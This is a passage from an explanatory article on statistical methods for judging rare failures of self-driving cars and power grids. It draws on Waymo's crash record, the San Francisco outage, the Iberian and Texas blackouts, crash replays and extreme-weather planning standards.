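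Waymo replies that pooling miles from different software versions is consistent with normal practice in vehicle safety research, where studies of automatic braking often combine several manufacturers' systems, and that recent miles make up most of its total. This is a good defense of pooling for estimating how many injuries the fleet has prevented so far. But an evaluator deciding whether to approve the next release can use the old miles only with a reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe. Tests that replay earlier scenarios provide some evidence of this, but they can miss a fault that the update has introduced outside those scenarios.

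Crash risk also varies by place. Human drivers have about 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where Waymo operates, and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a million miles without such a crash is stronger evidence of safety in San Francisco. A good average across cities can also hide a poor result in one of them. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a later period and leave out minor crashes. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so the number of miles driven in snow is close to zero, however many miles the fleet covers in total.

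### Adding what the engineers already know

Engineers usually have evidence besides the miles driven, from inspecting the design and running it in simulators, and ignoring it seems wasteful. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the driving record. The evaluator starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, then raises the probability of the rates that fit the record well and lowers the rest. But hardly anyone can justify a full set of probabilities for rates around one failure in 100 million miles, and details of the prior that nobody thought about can decide the result.

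*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, to Kalra and Paddock's problem. The evaluator specifies only part of a prior belief, for example that there is a 90% chance that the rate is at or below some very low value, ε. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

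Let c be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let θ be the acceptable limit. After n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts all of c exactly at ε, because that is the good rate that predicts a clean record least well. It puts the remaining 1 − c just above θ, because that is the unacceptable rate that predicts a clean record best. The confidence that the rate is acceptable is then at least

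c·e^(−εn) / [c·e^(−εn) + (1 − c)·e^(−θn)]

If θ is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, then with a prior confidence of 90%, reaching 95% takes 76 million miles without a death, a little over a quarter of the distance Kalra and Paddock required. With a prior confidence of 50%, it takes 300 million miles, slightly more than they required, and with a prior confidence of 95%, it takes none.

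The last case illustrates the main objection to the method, which is that a confident enough prior can determine the whole result, and the people most likely to be confident are the ones who built the controller. Defenders can fairly answer that the formula makes the assumption explicit. A regulator can replace the 90% with 50% and see that the required distance quadruples. But somebody still has to justify the 90%. This is hardest for learned controllers, which most need a strong prior, because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining such assurance before a system goes into use.

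A single death sharply reduces the guaranteed confidence. If the prior allows a rate of zero, the least favourable version puts all of the 90% at zero, and one death rules that rate out and leaves no confidence at all. The evaluator therefore has to set a floor, a rate that no real car could go below. With a floor of one death per 10 billion miles, one death during those 76 million miles would cut the guaranteed confidence from 95% to about 16%. The true confidence may be much higher, but the partial statement can't support it.

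### Extrapolating from near misses

A record without disasters may still contain plenty of near misses, and extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that uses them. The evaluator picks a severity threshold and looks at how far the events beyond it go. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow one formula, the generalised Pareto distribution, if the threshold is high enough:

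P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ, the scale, is the typical size of an excess, and ξ, the shape, determines how quickly larger excesses become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive shape gives a heavy tail like the one for American blackouts, while a negative shape gives a tail that ends at a fixed point.

Suppose a car makes 10,000 approaches to crossings without a collision but comes within 2 metres of a pedestrian in 100 of them. The evaluator sets the threshold at 2 metres and estimates a scale of 0.4 metres, so a collision is five scale units past the threshold. The chance that a near miss becomes a collision is about 0.0001 if the shape is −0.15, about 0.007 if it is 0, and about 0.03 if it is 0.2. Because one approach in 100 is a near miss, the chance of a collision per approach is about one in a million, one in 15,000 or one in 3,200, respectively.

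So the estimated collision probability changes by a factor of about 300 over a range of shapes that are hard to distinguish with only 100 near misses. The standard error of a fitted shape is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k for k near misses, which is 0.1 if the fitted shape is 0. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.2 to 0.2. At −0.2, the tail ends exactly at the collision point and the formula gives a probability of zero. At 0.2, it gives three collisions in 10,000 approaches. The rule of three gives the same upper limit for 10,000 approaches without a collision, so the near misses provide a best estimate but don't lower the upper limit.

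A threshold of 5 metres would produce more near misses, which would help, but it would also include a lot of ordinary driving that has nothing to do with collisions. Bai and Lam mention this sensitivity to tuning choices as a reason to doubt the error bars from such methods. The near misses also have to be separate events. A car that spends three seconds close to a pedestrian produces dozens of sensor readings, and the evaluator should keep only the closest.

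Driving studies have had mixed success using extreme value theory to estimate collision rates from near misses. *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) predicted right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights from the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. At seven junctions, the prediction fell within the range estimated from past crashes. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation and Implications for Autonomous Vehicles* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) found that the estimated collision rate depends heavily on the choice of near-miss measure.

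Near misses help estimate the risk of a disaster only if the disaster is a near miss that went a little further. Rear-end collisions often are. A driver follows a Waymo too closely, the Waymo stops, and the driver brakes late. A slightly later reaction would turn a gap of 1 metre into a crash, and small gaps are common enough to measure. But suppose the car's software sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian. All the recorded near misses involve pedestrians it detected and braked for, so their distances can't be used to estimate how often it would fail to brake at all. Similarly, a record of gaps to other road users would not have shown what the car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco would do with a person underneath it.

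Developers sometimes count disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver takes over, and extrapolate the falling trend. Zhao and colleagues argue that this can't support a safety claim. Fewer takeovers might mean that the controller has improved or that the test drivers have come to trust it more.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

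At some of those signals, though, a car would send a request for a remote worker to confirm its reading of the situation. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. Fortune reported that some stopped at the lights with their hazard lamps blinking and others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five of the cars at the junction outside his home.

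The city was asking people to stay off the roads so that emergency crews could get through. Waymo paused the service that evening, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon. Since then, Waymo has been sending the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions with less delay when the traffic lights are out, and it has promised to revise its emergency procedures.

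Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith raised other possible explanations, such as a loss of wireless service or cars rejecting the advice they received. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another, which is hard to organise in a system that handles every car separately.

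A calculation shows why smaller outages gave so little warning. In a hypothetical city, 40 remote workers take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. During an outage, each moving car sends a request every ten minutes on average. A fleet of 500 cars sends about 50 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. A fleet of 1,000 would send 100 a minute, more than the workers can answer, so cars queue until only 800 are moving. At any moment about 200 are stopped, each for two and a half minutes. With 2,000 cars, 1,200 are stopped, each for 15 minutes. The software in each car is the same throughout. The calculation leaves out stopped cars blocking others, which would make matters worse.

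A rate per mile can't represent this because it treats every mile as a separate trial with the same chance of failure. In the invented city, that chance depends on how many other cars need help at the same moment. The error bars are also too narrow. If a record contains 400 stranded cars, the usual formula gives a relative error of 1/√400, or 5%. But if those cars came from two outages of 200 cars each, the record contains only two independent events, and the relative error is about 70%.

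The 7,000 crossings would not have been very reassuring in advance either. If all of them ended without a collision and the crossings were independent, the rule of three puts the chance of a collision at a dark signal below about one in 2,300. That bound is useful, but it doesn't measure whether an ambulance could get through.

Similar failures have followed, from different causes. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese operator Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that this seems to have caused several crashes. On 4 July, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco, where many people had lost phone service. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Koopman told the station that Waymo has only a few dozen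 remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. Cars with the same software are also likely to repeat each other's mistakes. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into the same construction closure on Route 101, one of the incidents that led California to ban Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

For a claim about citywide outages, the number of trials is the number of outages, and a fleet may encounter only a few large ones in a decade. The approximation 3/n fails for so few trials, so the evaluator has to solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 exactly. If a fleet got through three large outages without blocking the streets, the evaluator could conclude only that its chance of blocking them in the next one is below 63%.

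## Reconstructing past blackouts and crashes

Three large outages count as only three trials, but each leaves hours of recordings. A reconstruction is a simulation built from those recordings to reproduce the disaster. An evaluator can then change the conditions or swap the controller.

Engineers first align the timestamps of all the recordings to one clock. An error of one second can make an effect appear to come before its cause in a cascade where plants disconnect within a second of each other, though it is harmless in the study of a four-day power shortage. They then build a model of the grid or road, start it in the state that preceded the disaster, and check whether it reproduces the recorded sequence of events.

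A grid model can match the recordings and still be wrong, because it has thousands of adjustable values and investigators can't measure all of them after the event. If the recorded voltage rose by 15 kilovolts, they might reproduce the rise by assuming either that the plants absorbed less reactive power than their owners reported or that the lines carried less current. These two assumptions could lead to different conclusions about what would have prevented the blackout. So the model also has to predict recordings that nobody used to adjust it, such as the voltages at other substations or the times of later disconnections.

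It makes sense only then to change one condition, or insert a different controller, and run the disaster again, which is called a counterfactual run. An evaluator who changes two conditions at once can't tell from the result which of them mattered.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power. It was the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first that began with excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel published the sequence of events in October 2025 and its analysis of the causes in a final report in March 2026.

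The trouble started with oscillations, in which power surges back and forth across a grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report, describes two episodes. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, came from the power electronics at a site in southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the European grid swung slowly against each other. Spanish and French operators cut Spain's exports and reconnected some internal lines. This damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

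Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that could bring the voltage back down by absorbing reactive power. But operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and reconnecting them required a person to decide and act. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

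Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed stayed in a constant ratio to the active power they produced, whatever the voltage did. As their output fell, they therefore absorbed less reactive power, although the grid needed them to absorb more. At a power factor of 0.98, the ratio of reactive to active power is tan(arccos(0.98)), or about 0.2. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at this power factor, a drop of 500 megawatts would have left about 100 megavars of reactive power unabsorbed.

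At 12:32:57, an overvoltage relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation. Plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16. Another 928 megawatts across five provinces disconnected within about two seconds. By 12:33:19, Iberia's grid was losing synchronization with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21 every alternating-current line to France and Morocco had disconnected.

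### Why each disconnection raised the voltage

These plants were absorbing reactive power. The Granada group was taking in 165 megavars just before its transformer tripped, and the loss of that absorption raised the voltage at neighbouring plants. Losing a power station often lowers the voltage nearby instead, because the station was supplying reactive power.

The lines added to the surplus. A high-voltage line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, even when it carries little power, and consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of its current. When plants in the south-west stopped sending power across the country, the current in some lines fell. Halving the current cuts a line's consumption to a quarter, while its production continues. Rooftop solar panels were also switching off because of the high voltage. Homes that had been using their own solar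 power then drew on the grid, which left less power to travel along some of the long lines and reduced their current further.

Higher voltage tripped more relays, and each trip raised the voltage again. The margin was small because Spain sometimes let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some owners had set their relays to trip below the required level, or without the delay that would have kept their plants connected through a brief spike.

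At the first trip, the transmission voltage at Granada was 417.9 kilovolts. That is below even the 420-kilovolt limit that applies in most of Europe, so the looser 435-kilovolt limit doesn't explain the trip. The relay was measuring the other side of the transformer, where the transformer's fixed ratio made the voltage higher relative to its nominal value. An operator watching the transmission grid would have seen an acceptable voltage until the plants disconnected.

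The automatic defences worked as designed but didn't help. They cut off customers when the frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of power, but this also reduces the load on the lines and can push the voltage higher. Manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, so only devices that regulate voltage automatically could have acted in time. Several of the conventional power stations that Spain relied on for voltage control had met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time that morning.

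### What the panel could and couldn't reproduce

The voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute. Albustami and Taha point out that the panel's static models, which calculate steady states but not the motion between them, reproduced only 3 to 4 kilovolts of that rise. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the physics gives good reason to believe this. But because the models miss most of the rise, they are a poor guide to quantities in counterfactual runs, such as how many megavars would have been enough.

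The panel also tested the popular explanation that Spain had too little inertia. Inertia, which solar panels lack, is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning at the same speed, which slows any change in frequency. When the panel simulated the event with much more inertia, Iberia still fell out of step with its neighbours. The plants disconnected so quickly that the extra spinning mass could not compensate for the weakening electrical pull that held Iberia in step. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, cites this finding against commentators who had blamed the lack of inertia.

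Luis Rouco Rodríguez of Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid had reached a different conclusion in a study that appeared before the final report, described in *Spanish blackout 2025* (Malý, 2025). He estimated that inertia was about 35% below the level ENTSO-E recommends and noted that only one gas-fired plant was running in southern Spain, where a more cautious operating mode would have had five. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A gas plant provides both inertia and automatic voltage control, so a simulation run that raises only the inertia doesn't test the effect of more voltage control. Four more gas plants might well have prevented the blackout if they had controlled voltage better than the conventional plants already running.

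Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from missing data. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's caveats. Owners of some plants that tripped before the blackout had no fault records, so the panel couldn't determine why those plants disconnected. Some clocks were too inaccurate to put the fastest events in order. The grid operators couldn't observe parts of the system, so the panel had to estimate how much generation was lost, and its list of events may omit some trips. According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, the grid operators in Portugal and France supplied the data promptly, but the panel found it harder to get data from third parties in Spain. The trade publication Digital Substation adds that Spain and its neighbours had too few phasor measurement units, which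 take precisely timed readings many times a second, for a full reconstruction of the oscillations.

The overall mechanism rests on many independent recordings, but these gaps make it much less certain which plant set off which in the two seconds after 12:33:16, or whether one particular relay setting would have stopped the cascade. The panel recommended saving a snapshot of the European grid model immediately after any major event, so that the next investigators can start from the true state of the grid.

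### A test grid with the same weaknesses

Albustami and Taha, two engineers at Vanderbilt University, revised their study in 2026 to draw on the panel's final report. They wanted to know whether operators could have seen the cascade coming while the transmission voltages were still within limits. Their method starts at the relay. If z is the voltage the relay measures and V is the voltage at which it trips, the remaining margin is

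h = V − z

For each possible event, such as a plant tripping or an operator disconnecting a reactor, the method calculates the largest voltage rise at that relay before slower controls can respond, and divides the rise by h. A result of 1 or more means the voltage will reach the relay's setting. The method then treats each tripped plant as a new event and adds up the effects. For example, if disconnecting plant A uses 110% of plant B's margin and 70% of plant C's, B trips. If disconnecting B uses another 50% of C's margin, the total reaches 120% and C trips too, although it would have stayed connected if only A had tripped.

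Albustami and Taha compared the method with full simulations on four standard test grids. Of 185 events, 55 caused a further plant to trip within a second. The method flagged all 55, along with 5 harmless events, and correctly classified 122 as safe. It was less accurate at predicting how far a cascade would spread, because it tended to predict too many later trips.

They then used a larger, invented grid with 2,000 buses, or connection points. It does not model Iberia, but they gave three of its plants the sizes and reactive power absorption of the first plants to disconnect in Spain. In their first version, the voltage at the most exposed plant rose to within a millionth of the relay setting, and nothing tripped. Variants with smaller margins or fewer conventional generators lost up to four plants. None of the 57 simulations ended in a collapse.

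So they changed the grid in ten ways to make it more like Spain's. They added more fixed-power-factor plants, ran fewer conventional units, created a surplus of reactive power and weakened the links to neighbouring areas. This time, when the plants reduced their output by 708 megawatts over 48 seconds, one plant tripped after 15.2 seconds and 14 more tripped within the next two seconds. The area separated from its neighbours 4.1 seconds after the first trip. In Spain, the lines to France opened 5.1 seconds after the first disconnection at Badajoz.

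That agreement should not carry much weight. Most of the ten changes follow facts in the panel's report, but a few are assumptions, including the amount of rooftop solar and the factor of 15 by which the two engineers increased the impedance of the links. With a factor of 12, separation takes 9.3 seconds, and with a factor of 10 it takes 18 seconds. Compared with what happened in Spain, the simulated voltage also rises more slowly, generation is lost faster, and the first plant to trip is one named after Seville rather than Granada.

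The counterfactual runs are more informative, because they compare the invented grid with itself.

| Change to the stressed grid | Plants tripped before separation | Time of separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 19.2 seconds |
| Plants don't reduce their output | 0 | None within 100 seconds |
| Plants regulate voltage | 0 | None within 100 seconds |
| Reactive absorption continues after a plant trips | 6 | 55.1 seconds |
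| No added surplus of reactive power | 4 | 40.2 seconds |
| Plants have no overvoltage relays | 0 | 84.2 seconds |

The fourth row isolates the feedback. The same plant trips first, at the same moment, but its disconnection no longer removes any absorption, and the fast cascade stops after five plants. The area still separates eventually, because of a slow oscillation that grows over many cycles. The third row tests the controllers. It keeps the weather, demand and network the same but replaces the rule that each plant follows, and the cascade doesn't start.

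### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Albustami and Taha conclude that the blackout's minute-by-minute path was a black swan, a rare event that hardly anyone could have predicted, and that its mechanism was a gray rhino, a large and visible threat that people neglect. Nobody could have predicted that two oscillations, the response to them and a fast drop in renewable output would coincide. But the small margins, the fixed power factors and the hand-operated reactors were all visible beforehand.

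The two engineers designed their tool after learning what to look for, so hindsight may have shaped it. But UKERC reports that Spain's grid operator had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants as a shortfall and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. The panel also noticed close similarities to a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe. Another ENTSO-E panel has traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage as well, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

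The method can recognise a mechanism without giving operators a useful warning. In the stressed grid, just before the plants reduced their output, it flagged that reduction as dangerous, along with 45 of the 73 other events on its list. An operator who received 46 warnings would learn that the whole grid was fragile, but would have little idea which event to prevent first. The method also needs data that operators often lack. After allowing for measurement error, it could declare 110 of the 185 events on the four standard grids safe using direct measurements at the relays, but none using only transmission-side measurements, which are what many control rooms have. An uncertainty in the relay settings of just 1% of the nominal voltage also removed nearly all the guarantees. A controller trained to keep transmission voltages within limits would have had the same blind spot, and a simulation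 without the relay-side voltages would not have revealed it.

### Texas in February 2021

The Texas blackout four years earlier unfolded much more slowly. A winter storm froze power plants and disrupted their fuel supply while demand for heating soared, and the operator had to cut customers off for days. *An Open-source Extendable Model and Corrective Measure Assessment* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed the blackout on a synthetic grid with 606 generators and 3,206 lines and transformers, adjusted to match public data about the real grid.

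For each hour, the simulation uses the demand forecast and the generating capacity that was still available to find the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading a line. If there is none, it disconnects customers in small steps until a solution exists. *How Much Demand Flexibility Could Have Spared Texas from the 2021 Outage?* (2022) uses a similar loop, which also keeps at least 2,300 megawatts in reserve to avoid a total collapse. The calculation ignores reactive power and treats every voltage as normal. These simplifications are reasonable for an energy shortage, but they would make it impossible to reproduce the Iberian blackout.

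The simulated shortfall over the event was 929.6 gigawatt-hours, against 998.8 in reality, a difference of about 7%. The figures agree partly because both depend on the same forecast, made seven days ahead. Wu and colleagues define the real shortfall as that forecast minus the electricity customers used, and the simulation starts from the same forecast. If it was too low for such extreme cold, both figures are too low. They also report that the model captures which regions suffered most, but they had fed the recorded regional pattern of disconnections into the simulation, so that comparison doesn't test the model on unused data.

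The counterfactual runs produced differences too large for such errors to explain. Protecting 60% of generating capacity against cold reduced the shortfall from 929.6 to 40.8 gigawatt-hours, and protecting about 80% eliminated it. Each gigawatt of new direct-current lines to neighbouring grids saved 64.1 gigawatt-hours, and each gigawatt of agreed reductions in demand saved 67.5. Even if every extra gigawatt of lines had saved as much as the first, matching the 60% protection would have taken about 14 gigawatts.

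The savings also depended heavily on location. Protecting one gigawatt of gas plant saved 37 gigawatt-hours in the Far West zone and 12 in the neighbouring West zone, while protecting a gigawatt of coal plant in the East zone saved only 0.3. The measures also overlapped, so new lines saved less once more plants could run in the cold. Adding up the savings from separate runs would therefore have overstated those of a combined programme.

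The 60% result depends on an optimistic assumption about fuel. The model includes protection for power plants but not for the wells and pipelines that supply their gas. Wu and colleagues partly allow for this by limiting each protected gas plant to the output of other gas plants in its county. But a protected plant would have competed with those other plants for the same scarce gas, so the real benefit could have been smaller. The public list of plant outages was also incomplete, because some owners refused to let the grid operator disclose theirs.

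### Replaying fatal crashes

Researchers reconstruct road crashes mainly to insert a different controller. The best-known example is *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), in which Waymo researchers put their software into fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, a city that partly overlaps the company's service area. They started with all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017 and kept 72 that involved a suitable passenger vehicle on a mapped road with a speed limit of 45 mph or less. An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and, where available, the vehicles' data recorders. The firm didn't know that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for.

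The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with the Waymo. If the human driver had been going 20 mph over the limit, a Waymo that started from the same place and kept to the limit would reach the junction seconds later and miss the collision by luck. So the researchers worked out where and when the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted, and set the Waymo's starting point so that it would arrive there at that moment unless it acted to avoid the crash. It started far enough back that the other vehicle was beyond the range of its sensors. The simulated driver of the other vehicle never braked or swerved, even if the real one had, which made the test harder.

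In 52 of the 91 simulations, the Waymo replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action began the sequence, and avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react to someone else. It avoided 32 of these crashes (82%) and reduced the severity of 4. In the remaining 3, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that the Waymo avoided or reduced the severity of all 20 crashes that involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

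The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than the responder results. Several of the initiating drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or lost control, and software that obeys traffic lights and doesn't fall asleep will avoid such crashes almost by definition. The responder results test skill in an emergency, but there are only 39 of them. Each comes from a single run that treats the reconstructed speeds and positions as exact, although a police report may leave considerable doubt about both.

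Crash records also contain only drivers who failed to avoid a crash. Suppose ordinary drivers escape 95 out of 100 emergencies of a certain kind. The records will hold only the other five, so a replay compares the software with the drivers who crashed. Another ordinary driver, put into the same five emergencies, would probably escape some of them, so the 82% figure can't show that the software is better than an average driver. Showing that would require also simulating an attentive human in the same emergencies, a comparison that Scanlon and colleagues left for later work.

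More recent tests generate many scenarios from a single type of crash. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) began with 143 filmed crashes between passenger cars in China and focused on the most common type, rear-end collisions. Varying the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the front car's deceleration in small steps gave 60,480 scenarios. Baidu's Apollo driving software controlled the rear car. A search algorithm that concentrated on dangerous combinations found about 97% of the scenarios that ended in a crash.

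Zhou estimated speeds from video by counting the frames a car took to pass between two points. At 25 frames a second, a car that covers 6 metres in 10 frames is travelling at 15 metres per second. If the count is off by one frame, the true speed is 16.7 or 13.6 metres per second. An evaluator can account for errors of this size by testing a family of scenarios that covers a range of speeds, which a single replay can't do.

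However, the way Zhou chose the ranges removed much of the danger. With outliers removed, the front car's average deceleration in these scenarios never exceeds about 1.85 metres per second squared, which is gentle compared with the 6 that the European cut-in rule assumes an ordinary car can reach. The road is always straight and dry, in clear daylight with nothing blocking the view, because each of those conditions was the most common in the crash records. If the conditions were independent, only about one in eight of the 143 crashes would have had all of them. The scenarios also leave out icy roads and hidden cars, which are the kind of hazard an evaluator of rare disasters wants to keep.

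### Failures that human crashes don't contain

Databases of human crashes include many caused by drunkenness, speeding and inattention, but none in which software misclassified a pedestrian as a shadow or a faulty update reached a thousand cars overnight. Replaying these crashes tests whether a controller avoids human mistakes. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the crashes they studied may not represent those an automated fleet would have, and warn against treating their results as a full estimate of its safety.

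Even when a replay starts from the right situation, the scoring method can hide a machine's failures. Scanlon and colleagues calculated severity from the first collision in each sequence. In the San Francisco crash of October 2023, much of what the Cruise car did wrong came after the first impact, when it pulled over with a person underneath and dragged them 20 feet. A replay scored on the first impact would leave out the dragging. A replay with one automated car also could not reproduce the San Francisco power outage, where the trouble came from hundreds of cars requesting help at once.

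Developers can reduce the bias by reconstructing their own incidents as well. Waymo considers every collision it observes, on the road or in outside databases, for a library of several thousand test scenarios. This catches repeats of known machine failures, but a failure unique to the software enters the library only after it has happened or someone has imagined it.

Grid controllers have the same problem, since people and conventional automation were running the grid in every blackout on record. The evaluator also has to choose when the controller takes over. If it starts at 12:32:57 on the day of the Iberian blackout, it has to deal with the disconnected reactors and the lightly loaded lines. If it starts at noon, it might handle the oscillations differently and never reach the dangerous state. Both runs are worth doing, but they measure different abilities. A controller that acts every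 five minutes, like those in the simulated grids described earlier, would have had at most one decision in the last 90 seconds, so only the earlier start could test it fairly.

### Why a replay doesn't give a failure rate

The failure probability depends on how often each kind of dangerous situation arises and how often the controller fails in it. A replay gives some information about the second, for situations that have already happened to someone else. It gives almost none about the first, because the controller's behaviour changes which situations it meets. Suppose human drivers have 100 fatal crashes over some distance, and a controller avoids 90 of them in replay. If the controller also causes 20 fatal crashes that no human would have caused, it will have 30 over the same distance, but replaying the original 100 will show only 10.

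Making a family of scenarios larger doesn't solve this. Zhou's 60,480 scenarios are evenly spaced, so a combination of speeds that occurs every minute counts the same as one that occurs once a year. The fraction that end in a crash would be a probability only if each scenario were weighted by how often it happens on real roads.

For blackouts, the main limit is the small number of events. One overvoltage collapse in about 20 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average rate anywhere from one every 4 years to one every 800. The panel's 472 pages explain that collapse in great detail but don't narrow the range. Information about how often the grid comes close to the same state can narrow it. In that state, the sun is strong, lines are lightly loaded, there is little automatic voltage control, and many of the grid's reactors are disconnected. Such hours occur even in years without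 a blackout, and ordinary operating records contain them.

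## Generating extreme conditions that the record lacks

A grid's operating record becomes less useful as its power plants, demand and software change, but weather like that of 70 years ago could still happen. An evaluator can take an old cold spell, work out how it would affect today's grid, and test the controller under those conditions. This is the easiest source of extreme conditions because the measurements already exist.

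### Seventy years of Texas winters

Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues (2021), in *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?*, applied this idea to the Texas blackout. They took hourly temperatures since 1950 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. For each hour and place, they measured the need for heating as

max(65 − T, 0)

where T is the outdoor temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and 65 is a standard indoor temperature. They averaged this over the area that the Texas grid serves, weighting each place by its population in 2020. The result estimates how much heating each resident would need if an old cold spell hit the Texas of today.

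A storm in December 1989 was substantially more severe over its worst six hours than the one in February 2021. Over two days the two were about equal, and storms in 1951 and 1983 came close. The grid operator had nevertheless estimated that demand in an extreme winter would peak at 67,208 megawatts. It later estimated that demand in February 2021 would have reached 76,819 megawatts if it had not cut customers off. The 1989 storm caused less than three hours of rolling blackouts, so anyone looking only at the grid's blackout record would have thought it was a minor event.

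The length of a cold spell matters as well as its depth. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) reports a simulation of the current Texas grid under 71 years of past weather. The largest shortfall occurred in February 2021. Several earlier cold spells produced similar peak shortages, but none lasted nearly as long. The 2021 frost was the longest in seven decades, with an estimated return period of 141 years, or a 1 in 141 chance each year.

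Eight other cold spells caused severe shortages in the simulation. Nine in 71 years is about one every eight years, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 17 years. That estimate is useful for a grid that has existed in its current form for only a few years, but it does not account for Texas's significant warming since 1951. The 141-year figure is also an extrapolation, because it is about twice the length of the 71-year record. Doss-Gollin and colleagues warn that return periods like these depend on the estimation method. They also left out freezing rain. A full test of a controller would need a model of which power plants and gas wells freeze at a given temperature.

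### Benchmark weather for grid planners

In June 2023 FERC, the American energy regulator, ordered a standard requiring planners to test their grids against extreme heat and cold. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, produced *TPL-008-1* in response. Under it, the planners in each weather zone must agree on one heat event and one cold event. They must consider at least 40 years of temperature data, and each event must be among the 20 most extreme by three-day average temperature. Enforcement began in April 2026, with requirements phasing in over several years, according to *Extreme Weather Rules Reshape Utility Planning* by the weather-data company DTN.

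The zones exist because one cold spell can cause failures at several companies at once. If each planner chose its own event, one might count on importing power from a neighbour that the same weather would have left short. According to NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024), NERC drew the zones in consultation with climate-data experts, who evaluated modelled weather for 1980 to 2022 and more than 80 years of projections. NERC's *Project 2023-07 Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* supplies the 40 hottest and 40 coldest three-day averages for each zone, so planners don't have to compile their own. Planners then adjust the demand, generation and transmission in their grid models to fit the chosen event. Plants and lines that would fail together in such weather are supposed to be out of service from the start of the simulation.

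A planner can comply with a fairly mild event, though. If the 20 coldest averages in 40 years came from 20 separate cold spells, a spell at least as cold as the mildest of them would occur every two years on average. From 2030, planners could also meet the 40-year minimum with data that no longer include December 1989. Ranking by three-day averages also doesn't account for how long the cold lasts, and its duration made February 2021 exceptional in the 71-year simulation. The standard requires planners to examine bad weather, but meeting it doesn't imply any particular failure rate.

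### Drawing new years from a statistical model

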